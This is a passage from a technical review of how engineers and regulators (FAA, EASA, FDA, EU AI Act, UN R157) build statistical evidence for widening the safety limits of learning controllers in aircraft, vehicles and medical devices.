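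Their arithmetic doesn't depend on the technology, so it applies to neural networks as much as to 1993 software. It rules out a purely statistical demonstration, but not one that combines operating records with other evidence.

### Hours near the edge

Total hours exaggerate the evidence for a wider envelope because most of them come from the middle of the current one. Take an invented record of 30,000 clean hours, divided by how much of the permitted deviation the system was using:

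| Deviation as a share of the limit | Hours | Failure rate per hour in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 24,000 | Below 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50–90% | 5,700 | Below 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90–100% | 300 | Below 10⁻² |
| Beyond the limit | 0 | No bound |

Only 1% of the recorded time was in the band near the edge, so the bound there is 100 times weaker than the one for the whole record. The overall bound of 10⁻⁴ per hour still holds if the system keeps dividing its time the same way, but a wider envelope is likely to change that. If the controller spends 20% of its time in that band instead of 1%, the record no longer rules out a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per hour from the band alone. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁴ within the band would take 30,000 hours there, or 3 million hours in total if the system still spent 1% of its time in it. A better controller would need an even longer record, because it stays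 closer to the desired state and spends less time near the limit.

Beyond the limit there are hardly any data, because protection keeps the system out, so any failure rate for that region is an extrapolation.

Many hours of data can also contain little variety. If all 300 hours near the edge came from one aircraft whose misaligned camera made it taxi to the left, they amount to little more than one observation. A useful record therefore includes the number of separate excursions, aircraft and conditions as well as the number of hours. The engineers should fix the bands before they look at the data, for the same reason they freeze a tightening rule before certification.

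### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines a clean record with what engineers knew beforehand. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and give more weight to the rates that fit the record better. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution for a system that has never been in service. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements, such as "we are 80% confident that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁵". It then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the most pessimistic result.

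Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this to a system that has just been approved. Let $q_L$ be the claimed probability of an accident per demand (one flight, for example), $p_L$ the confidence that the claim is true, and $q_H$ the worst probability that is plausible if it is false. The risk on the next demand is at most

$$p_L\, q_L + (1 - p_L)\, q_H.$$

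The bound is about 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and a worst case of 10⁻³. Almost all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so halving that chance would halve the bound. Improving the claim to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference.

Accident-free operation lowers the bound because it makes high failure rates less plausible. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the mathematics. If engineers have 80% confidence in a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand, 1,000 accident-free demands bring the bound down to 10⁻⁴. The zero-failure formula needs 30,000 demands to reach the same figure, but this comparison makes the Bayesian method look better than it is. The Bayesian result is an average over the engineers' uncertainty, not a limit that holds with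 95% confidence, and it depends on the 80% confidence being justified.

Strigini (2025) suggests reducing the doubt with backup claims. In his example, 90% confidence in 10⁻⁷ with a worst case of 10⁻² gives a risk of about 10⁻³. If other evidence guaranteed 10⁻⁴ even when the main claim was false, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. For a learning controller, a well-verified monitor and backup are the natural source of such a claim.

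### Building confidence in stages

Operators of new systems commonly start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast they may do so. The engineers supply a probability $P$ that the system contains no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If it has completed some amount of operation without one, the worst-case probability that it will also complete $k$ times as much again is

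$$\min_{0 \le s \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,s^{\,k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,s}.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record so far. If $s$ is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and if $s$ is close to 1, the fault is so mild that it will probably not cause a failure in the next period either. The worst case is in between, at $s \approx 0.69$ for $P = 0.92$ and $k = 5$, where the formula gives 95%.

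The paper's example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a controlled environment such as a mine. Five vehicles operate for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With $P = 0.92$, the operator can be 95% confident of another 600 mishap-free vehicle-months, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. But if ten new vehicles enter service every month, the growing fleet uses up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding three vehicles a month at first and ten a month after a year, so that the period covered by this confidence never falls below about 15 months. Further operation without a mishap keeps extending that period.

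Confidence in much longer operation depends almost entirely on the prior. These are the values of $P$ needed for 95% confidence:

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the same reasoning to explain airliner certification. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while the A320 family had already made over 62 million. The tests only have to support operating a small fleet for the first six months, and the flights made in those months then support operating a larger fleet for the next six.

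The method assumes that every demand has the same, independent probability of failure, so neither the system nor its use can change. A simple safety monitor in a mine could plausibly have a substantial chance of containing no dangerous faults, but Bishop and colleagues do not claim this for cars on public roads. They outline a version of the method that assumes a very low failure probability instead of zero, but it is useful only for short periods unless more evidence arrives. A single mishap destroys the confidence completely because it proves that the system has a fault.

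The method can show how long, and on how many aircraft, a given limit may stay in force. It cannot justify a wider limit, because widening the limit changes how the system is used. Engineers could treat each wider limit as a new system, try it on a few aircraft based on a new prior argument, and extend it to the fleet as hours without a mishap accumulate. Hours in the newly opened band matter most. Even then, 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance of a mishap in the period, which may be tolerable if the mishap would damage a truck but not if it would kill passengers.

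### Near misses, margins and interventions

Because accidents are rare, engineers also count more frequent events, such as near misses and interventions by protection. On their own, these counts do not tighten the bound on accidents. Suppose that protection intervened 60 times in 30,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, and succeeded every time. By the zero-failure formula, it fails in fewer than 3/60, or 5%, of interventions. Multiplying the two figures gives a bound of 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, the same as the bound from 30,000 hours without an accident, because the number of interventions cancels out. The same is true of near misses, unless engineers know from another source what fraction of them turn into accidents.

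Deliberate tests can supply that knowledge. If the backup also succeeds in 3,000 braking tests, its failure rate is below 0.1% per attempt, and the product falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But the tests must resemble real interventions, and planned braking on a dry runway may be much easier than braking in an emergency. Bishop and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it guards. A new controller may get into situations that the monitor handles badly.

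Near misses are more useful for finding faults. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that if each accident or near miss has some chance of leading to the removal of the defect behind it, the total number of accidents over the system's life is bounded. They add that repairs to a machine-learning system may not reduce its failure rate and could just make it fluctuate.

The remaining margin, the distance left to the limit, is useful because every run produces a measurement of it. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, fitted a statistical model to simulated taxi runs to estimate the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. The model combines the current camera image with the network's earlier estimates and the aircraft's previous position, and it can also forecast the probability a short time ahead. The operator can use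 a fall in this probability as a warning long before anything has failed.

Using margins to estimate the rate of very rare excursions is much riskier. If the largest deviation in a run averages 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a limit of 4.5 m is five standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per run that the aircraft exceeds the limit. A Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for maximum values, gives about 9 × 10⁻⁴ with the same average and standard deviation. These estimates differ by a factor of about 3,000, and data from the middle of the range are a poor guide to which is right at 4.5 m.

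The distance to a stated limit may also differ from the distance to danger. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) gives the example of an aircraft leaving a runway with a speed limit of 30 knots. The aircraft might lose directional control at 20 knots on ice, but only at 45 knots on a dry, gently angled exit. At 25 knots it is 5 knots below the limit in both cases, but on ice it is already 5 knots above the speed at which it might lose control.

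Intervention counts are also hard to interpret. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that many disengagements of self-driving cars, in which control passes to a human driver, have nothing to do with safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that after an intervention, no one can observe what would have happened without it. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate the other outcome from data logged before the intervention, and the result depends on their simulation model. A drop in interventions is also ambiguous, because the controller may have improved or the monitor may have started to miss problems.

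### When the controller changes

After a software update, it is uncertain how much the hours of use on the old version still count. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as "proven in use" only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a good system. They count old experience if engineers can argue that the new version is no worse. The argument is strong if the only change is an added independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have too. It is weaker for a bug fix, which can introduce new bugs.

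Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate the most that old evidence can contribute. Let $\phi$ be the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. The engineers want to show that the failure probability is below $p$, and beforehand they had some confidence that it was below a stricter target $\varepsilon$. With unlimited clean experience of the old version and $n$ clean demands on the new one, the worst-case confidence is

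$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\phi)(1-p)^n}.$$

Before the new version has handled any demands, $n = 0$ and the formula reduces to $\phi$. Even a perfect record for the old version, however long, therefore cannot raise initial confidence in the update above the confidence that the update did no harm. For $\phi = 0.9$, $p = 10^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the new version needs about 830 clean demands to reach 95% confidence. Starting with 80% confidence in the target and no old evidence, it would need about 1,730. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise found that old evidence helps most when there is little experience after the change.

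Engineers may know only that the new method usually produces systems at least as good as those from the old one. In that case, more clean experience with the old version can eventually lower the worst-case confidence in the new one, because the old version may have been unusually good for its method.

These arguments apply poorly to a retrained network, because retraining can improve its behaviour in some states and worsen it in others. Operators can guard against this by storing the software version with every record and keeping evidence about the controller separate from evidence about protection. Braking tests remain relevant after a network update if the backup hasn't changed, but the old intervention rate may no longer be relevant. A controller that learns continuously never accumulates hours on one version, so its operators have to rely mainly on the evidence about protection.

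### When conditions change

The data must be divided by operating condition as well as by distance from the edge. If 2% of the 30,000 hours were on wet runways and the aircraft was near the limit for 1% of those, the record contains only six hours near the edge in the wet. The bound for those conditions is 0.5 failures per hour, which is too loose to be useful.

The safeguard is to log the conditions and discount hours that don't match. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates the discount for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer operation. In its example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the engineers are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raised the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%.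 About 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect, and further winter data added little. The argument supports only a move to conditions that are probably no harder, so an operator could not use it to justify a wider envelope in winter from a summer record.

### Missing and false records

Under-reporting weakens the zero-failure bound. If only a fraction $r$ of failures reaches the record, a clean record of $n$ hours shows that the rate is below $3/(rn)$. For 30,000 hours, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ if half of all failures go unreported, and to 10⁻³ if nine in ten go unreported. Automatic logging is the main safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a mistake. Operators can also compare independent sources. If the monitor logs 40 excursions, a separate GPS recorder logs 30, and 24 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50,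 so about four are missing from both records. This estimate is too low if the same conditions cause both instruments to miss excursions.

Records can also be complete but too coarse. A log may show that a monitor made an error without showing whether it intervened needlessly or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead assessors to make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious. As a check, they recommend calculating the worst-case confidence with the missing detail treated as unknown. Their model still assumes that each recorded decision is labelled correctly, which is doubtful for interventions that analysts had to judge by simulation.

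False data are more dangerous when they are used directly to calculate a limit. Suppose a rule sets the taxiing aircraft's guaranteed deceleration at 0.05 m/s² below the average of 100 braking tests. The true average is 1.00 m/s², so the guarantee is 0.95 m/s² and the limit at a drift of 2 m/s is 5.29 m. If a fault or an attacker replaces five of the results with 3 m/s², the average rises to 1.10 m/s², the guarantee to 1.05 m/s² and the limit to 5.60 m. In the worst case, the aircraft would then stop 31 cm past the runway edge.

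A check against the backup's physical capability would reject a reading of 3 m/s². Using the median instead of the average would also help, because five false results out of 100 hardly move it. Neither method would stop an attacker who raised every result by 0.1 m/s². Digital signatures make it harder to alter records after the event, but false data from a faulty sensor would still be correctly signed. Engineers therefore need an independent measurement of braking, a cap on how far one batch of data can move the limit, and a fixed outer limit that usage data cannot move. With a cap of 0.1 m per batch, the false results would move the limit to 5.39 m instead of 5.60 m. The aircraft could still overrun by 10 cm in the worst case, so the cap mainly gives engineers time to find the error through the independent measurement before the next batch.

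## How regulators approve an envelope and its changes

Regulators can approve a frozen controller with its limits, a planned change to either, or a controller that keeps learning in service. As of October 2026, the American and European aviation authorities accept only frozen controllers and assess every update as a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also approves plans for future changes. None of these authorities has an established way to approve a safety-critical controller that learns in service without bounds set in advance.

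Widening the taxiing aircraft's limit from 4.47 to 5.29 m could fall into any of these categories. If engineers calculate the new limit on the ground and load it into the aircraft, they have made a new version. If the authority had already approved the rule for calculating the limit, the widening is a planned change. If the aircraft's own computer moves the limit as braking data come in, the system is learning in service, even if the network that steers the aircraft is frozen.

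### The FAA

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, traces the difficulty of certifying such systems to civil certification's assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Engineers can still verify a frozen network, which no longer learns, before it flies.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for what it calls learned AI. Whatever the technology, they require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably mitigated. The detailed guidance on software and hardware is not adequate, because it relies on tracing the design back to requirements, which does not work for learned weights. A manufacturer may retrain the network on data collected in service, but each new version has to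 go through safety assurance again. The time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update the network.

Learning AI changes in operation, so nobody can qualify each version, and assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring of their performance or recurrent certification. NASA's advice to the agency, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), is also limited to frozen networks. Under its approach, retraining on service data produces another static model that replaces the old one. The paper lists the kinds of evidence that an applicant should supply but does not specify how much is enough for a given level of risk.

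Until it has general rules, the FAA works case by case through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree how a novel design can comply. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, describe an early example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence satisfies the regulations.

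The network only gives advice, and Collins chose it partly because the risk was low. Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The altitude network is at level D. Its approval shows that a trained network can pass through the existing process, but it is little evidence that a network that moves the control surfaces could do the same.

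Learning controllers are more likely to be approved first on small drones. The FAA wants to gain experience where the risk is lower, and it suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could cause a loss of control. The same failure on an airliner would normally call for level A. The FAA had no draft policy on aircraft certification out for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

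### EASA and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from general guidance instead of individual projects. EASA sorts applications by the role they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system decides or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A neural network that taxis an aircraft would be Level 2 if a pilot supervised it and Level 3 otherwise.

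EASA's guidance calls for learning assurance, evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained network performs well enough on data it has not seen. One objective is to set a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new data, and another is to show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft doesn't degrade it. If the developers later change the computer the network runs on, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and they have to analyse which objectives to reassess.

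Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. Until formal rules take effect, it handles applications through special conditions written for each project. EASA published its first proposal for those rules in November 2025, covering Levels 1 and 2. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It would therefore not cover the "Have Leash" wingman, whose network learned by reinforcement.

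The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a new issue of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, but this draft does not yet give anyone a right to approval.

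Manufacturers will have to certify everything twice unless the FAA and EASA share a common standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has been writing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) issued that month still lists it as under development.

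The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network, and would rather see evidence about the finished product, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover every valid input. A committee report on what reinforcement learning would add is not due until June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

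Run-time assurance might let a learning controller qualify despite this restriction. ARP4754, the main guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets designers assign a component a level as low as C if an independent component at level A prevents its failures from becoming catastrophic. A learning controller at level C, guarded by a monitor and backup at level A, would then be within the scope of the new standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. An independent, verified backup is a much better reason, but EASA might still want more experience before accepting this argument for a flight-critical function.

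### A safety filter under military criteria

The US military certifies aircraft against a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, which was not written with safety filters in mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) studied how a neural network guarded by a control-barrier filter could comply. Earlier work had argued the case for a simple adaptive controller with a Simplex switch.

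The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers verify a set of controller properties $C_v$ and a set of vehicle properties $V_v$, and conclude that the aircraft has the safety properties $V_p$ it needs:

$$C_v \wedge V_v \;\therefore\; V_p.$$

With a filter, the argument becomes

$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p,$$

where $R_v$ stands for the verified properties of the filter, and $C'_v$ and $V'_v$ are properties of the controller and vehicle that should be easier to verify than the original ones. The symbol $\therefore$ means "therefore" in the sense of a reasoned judgement, not a mathematical proof. The engineers have to set out the reasoning for the reviewers, because the filter's test results alone do not show why the whole aircraft is safe.

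Rowanhill and colleagues went through sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet by the prescribed methods:

- Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software and eliminate its contribution to hazards. Nobody can check every output of the network, so the study relies on the filter to block the dangerous ones. This satisfies the criterion only in part, since the filter prevents only those hazards that its constraints describe. In the wingman analysis, for example, a minimum separation could be enforced this way, but not the preservation of test data.
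- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the integrated system. Complete coverage of the network is again impractical. Here the study finds no limitation in the alternative, because the function to verify is that the network and filter together keep the aircraft within its constraints.

The main claim of the resulting argument is that the combined system is safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. The engineers divide this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They must show that every command passes through the filter, that the filter finds an answer in time, and that it can satisfy all the constraints at once. They must also show that each barrier function correctly represents its constraint. This requires, among other things, a reviewed model of the vehicle, a table of the largest expected disturbances, the known delays,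 and the authority's signature on the constraint.

The study counts 51 pieces of evidence, although its breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 proofs and other mathematical analyses, and only a few items are simulation results. This mix suits a controller that engineers will retrain, because the argument already allows for unsafe commands from the network, and most of the evidence should therefore remain valid when the network is updated. Widening the envelope would affect much more of the evidence, because engineers would have to revise the constraint, the barrier function and the analyses that depend on them.

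This study used an abstract design, and no authority has accepted the argument for a real aircraft based on it. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to cover other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour. Those sections could easily contain more criteria that are hard to meet.

### Planned changes to medical devices

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the planned changes without another submission. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

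Take an invented insulin pump that predicts a patient's blood glucose half an hour ahead. It subtracts a margin of 20 mg/dL from the prediction and stops the insulin if the result is below 70, so in effect it stops at a prediction of 90. The margin covers predictions that turn out too high. The manufacturer hopes that more data will make the predictions accurate enough for a smaller margin, which would avoid needless interruptions. Its plan would have three parts:

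1. The description of modifications lists the permitted changes. The manufacturer may retrain the predictor every three months and may reduce the margin, but never below 15 mg/dL. The description also states whether software or people will make each change, and whether all pumps will receive the same one.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release an update. It might require new recordings from 300 patients whose data played no part in training. The predictions may exceed the true value by more than the margin in at most 1% of cases, and in at most 2% for any age group. If an update fails, the old version stays in use.
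3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. A smaller margin means fewer interruptions but leaves less in reserve when the glucose sensor reads too high. If the manufacturer retrains the predictor and cuts the margin together, an error in the new predictor would do more harm, so the protocol has to test both at once.

With an authorised plan, the manufacturer could move the stopping point from 90 to 85 after a successful test. Moving it to 83 would be outside the plan, however good the results were. The manufacturer also could not relax the 1% criterion after seeing the data, because a significant change to the plan needs another review. The FDA therefore approves the rule for widening, and how far the widening may go, before the evidence exists. The same principle applies to freezing a tightening rule before certification.

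Such a plan can include changes that software makes automatically in service. Approving it is then close to approving continuing learning, but the learning must stay within limits and pass tests that people set beforehand. The pump is a fairly favourable case because every prediction can be compared with a later glucose reading. The manufacturer would find it much harder to write a protocol for a failure that occurs once in a million hours.

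### Statistical rules for successive updates

A protocol that works for one update may fail over a long series. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes research on this problem by the agency and the University of California, San Francisco.

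The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate among the planned updates. With ten updates and a total of 5%, each test may pass an unacceptable update only 0.5% of the time. To keep an 80% chance of approving a given improvement, the manufacturer would need about 1.9 times as many independent test cases for each of these stricter tests as for a single test at 5%.

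*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), a paper from the project, studies a method that carries over the allowance from each successful test to the next. If the first update passes at 0.5%, the next can be tested at 1%, which is its own 0.5% plus the first one's. The overall risk stays below 5% because the allowance moves on only after an approval. If that approval was wrong, the series already contains the one error that counts towards the risk, and if it was right, the test did not use up the allowance. In the paper's experiments, such methods approved many more beneficial updates than the simple correction while still controlling the error rate.

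The same paper deals with manufacturers who cannot collect a new test set for each update. If they reuse the old one, developers may fit the next update to it, which is the same risk as choosing a margin and certifying it on the same data. The method limits what developers can learn from the test by reporting only coarse results, and it corrects for the different sequences of choices they could have made.

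Performance can also decline over a series of updates even when every test works as intended. If each version is allowed to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates can lower accuracy by five points. The protocol should therefore compare every update with the original version or a fixed standard, as well as with its predecessor.

These rules mostly assume that the patients or conditions stay the same. *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), by Jean Feng of the same project, drops that assumption. Her method runs several approval strategies side by side, from optimistic to cautious, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. One strategy withdraws approval altogether, in case no version is good enough any more. The guarantee covers average performance over time, so the method suits a diagnostic program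 that makes thousands of checkable predictions better than it suits a limit at a runway edge.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for continued learning. The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and a new one after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system in compliance as it changes.

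The article explicitly covers continuing learning, so it is broader than the aviation guidance. But it is much less detailed than the FDA's scheme, with no test protocol, acceptable error rate or method for handling a long series of updates. A provider could describe a rule for widening an envelope, with a fixed outer limit, and argue that each step is a predetermined change. A statement that the controller "will improve with use" should not be enough, because it doesn't identify which changes the first assessment covered.

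Article 43(4) does not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, which the Act leaves mainly to their own legislation. An aircraft manufacturer therefore cannot use the article to avoid assurance of a new version. However, EASA must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules for aircraft.

### Automated lane keeping

Regulators have already widened the limits in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It applies on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 and capped the speed at 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in June 2022, in force from January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

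The increase requires a car's sensors to detect obstacles much further ahead. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h and 130 m from 130 km/h, without counting any delay.

The regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The original version turns this into a formula for a slower car that cuts in front. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

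$$\frac{v_\text{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_\text{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² only just suffices, and the second allows for delay. At 60 km/h behind a car doing 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 m.

To get approval, a manufacturer must document its safety concept and let assessors audit it and the processes behind it. A technical service then tests the car on public roads and on a track with obstacles, braking vehicles and vehicles that cut in. The car must also record when the system is active and when it prompts the driver to take over.

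Service records can't have contributed much to the 2022 amendment, because Germany issued the first approval under the regulation, for a Mercedes-Benz system, in December 2021, and the cars went on sale only a month before the vote. The governments based the higher speed ceiling on technical requirements, and each manufacturer still had to show that its own system met them at higher speeds. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for 95 km/h in December 2024, well below the ceiling. Approving each system separately is sensible, because a general limit can't reflect how well a particular car brakes or detects what is around it.

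### Dynamic certification

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that approval should normally widen gradually. A regulator would approve a list of (use, context) pairs and keep revising it, instead of passing or failing a system once. A pair might be "deliver parcels by drone" and "in a suburb". They base the proposal on the approval of medicines, which begins with limited uses under close supervision and broadens as evidence comes in.

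The engineers first describe the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand. They then work through three stages of testing, and may go back to an earlier one at any time:

- In early-phase testing, they check the modules in the laboratory and build a mathematical model that can predict performance in different contexts.
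- In transitional testing, they operate the system in the real world under close control and deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
- In confirmatory testing, the system operates within its approved pairs and without extra restrictions, while people monitor it closely at first and less closely as experience grows.

In the paper's example, a delivery drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, and it may land on a delivery robot that shares the area. Let $p_1$ be the probability of losing the connection at each step and $p_2$ the probability of regaining it. At first the designers assume the two are equal, and the model gives a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the first stage and recalculate with separate values. They might then permit only contexts where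 $p_1$ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this limit, but a city centre might not, because buildings there block the signal.

The designers can also gain access to a context by changing how the drone is used. If it flies only between rooftops where it can land safely, the model finds a successful plan for any $p_1$ and $p_2$. The drone may have to wait on a roof for a very long time, so the designers would then have to add its battery to the model.

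Bakirtzis and colleagues address the objection that testing becomes unmanageable when the system, its use and its surroundings can all change. They answer that engineers can use the model to identify which tests matter, and that the model only has to provide part of the proof. This reduces the work but makes the choice of tests depend on the model. A model that contains only one robot and a grid of streets gives engineers no reason to test what happens when a child picks up the landed drone. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge the gap between formal models and reality, and accept that no guarantee can be infallible.

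They also acknowledge practical difficulties. Different organisations often develop different parts of a system and may not communicate their requirements well. The law would have to define the stages of deployment, and the tools for linking requirements to misbehaviour are not yet good enough.

The proposal gives no numerical criterion for moving from one stage to the next, which is the hardest decision. A 93% success rate is only an illustration, but a 7% chance of landing on a robot would be unacceptable in service. A short period without failures in a new context would give little evidence about rare failures. The comparison with medicines is also weaker for a system that continues to learn, because the controller may change between stages, whereas a drug's composition stays the same while doctors extend its use.

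The pairs define an operating envelope, not a deviation envelope. Engineers could combine the two by making the deviation limit part of each use. For example, the taxiing aircraft might have approval for a 5.29 m limit on dry runways and only 2.33 m on wet ones, both at a drift of 2 m/s. Each entry would need its own evidence.

### Who may widen the limits

The schemes differ mainly in whether the authority reviews each wider limit or only the rule that produces it:

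| Scheme | Who may widen the limits | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| FAA and EASA, frozen controllers | The manufacturer, once the new version has passed safety assurance | Tests and analysis of the new version |
| MIL-HDBK-516C with a safety filter (studied, not adopted) | The manufacturer, with the military authority's approval | A revised argument, barrier functions and supporting analyses |
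| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer alone, within the authorised plan | A passed test under the protocol |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | The provider alone, within the documented changes | Documentation of the changes and of continued compliance |
| UN Regulation 157 | Governments raise the general ceiling, and an approval authority raises the limit for each system | Audit, track tests and road tests |
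| Dynamic certification (proposed) | The regulator and designers, for each use and context | Models and staged tests, with no fixed threshold |

The FDA's scheme fits a deviation envelope best because engineers can describe in advance how the envelope will change. An aviation version could start the taxiing aircraft's envelope at 4.47 m and cap it at 5.75 m for the same drift, the most that perfect knowledge of the aircraft's braking and sensors could justify. The authority would approve the formula, the required braking tests and the data checks along with the first version. The manufacturer could then widen the envelope to 5.29 m when the tests supported it, while keeping the steering network frozen.

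DO-178C already provides part of what this requires. It lets developers keep certain values in a separate data file and verify a new file without repeating all the software tests, provided that they have already verified the program for the whole permitted range. This shows that the software handles a new limit correctly, but the protocol would still have to establish from measured braking and sensor errors that the limit is safe.

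## The trade-off between room to learn and assurance

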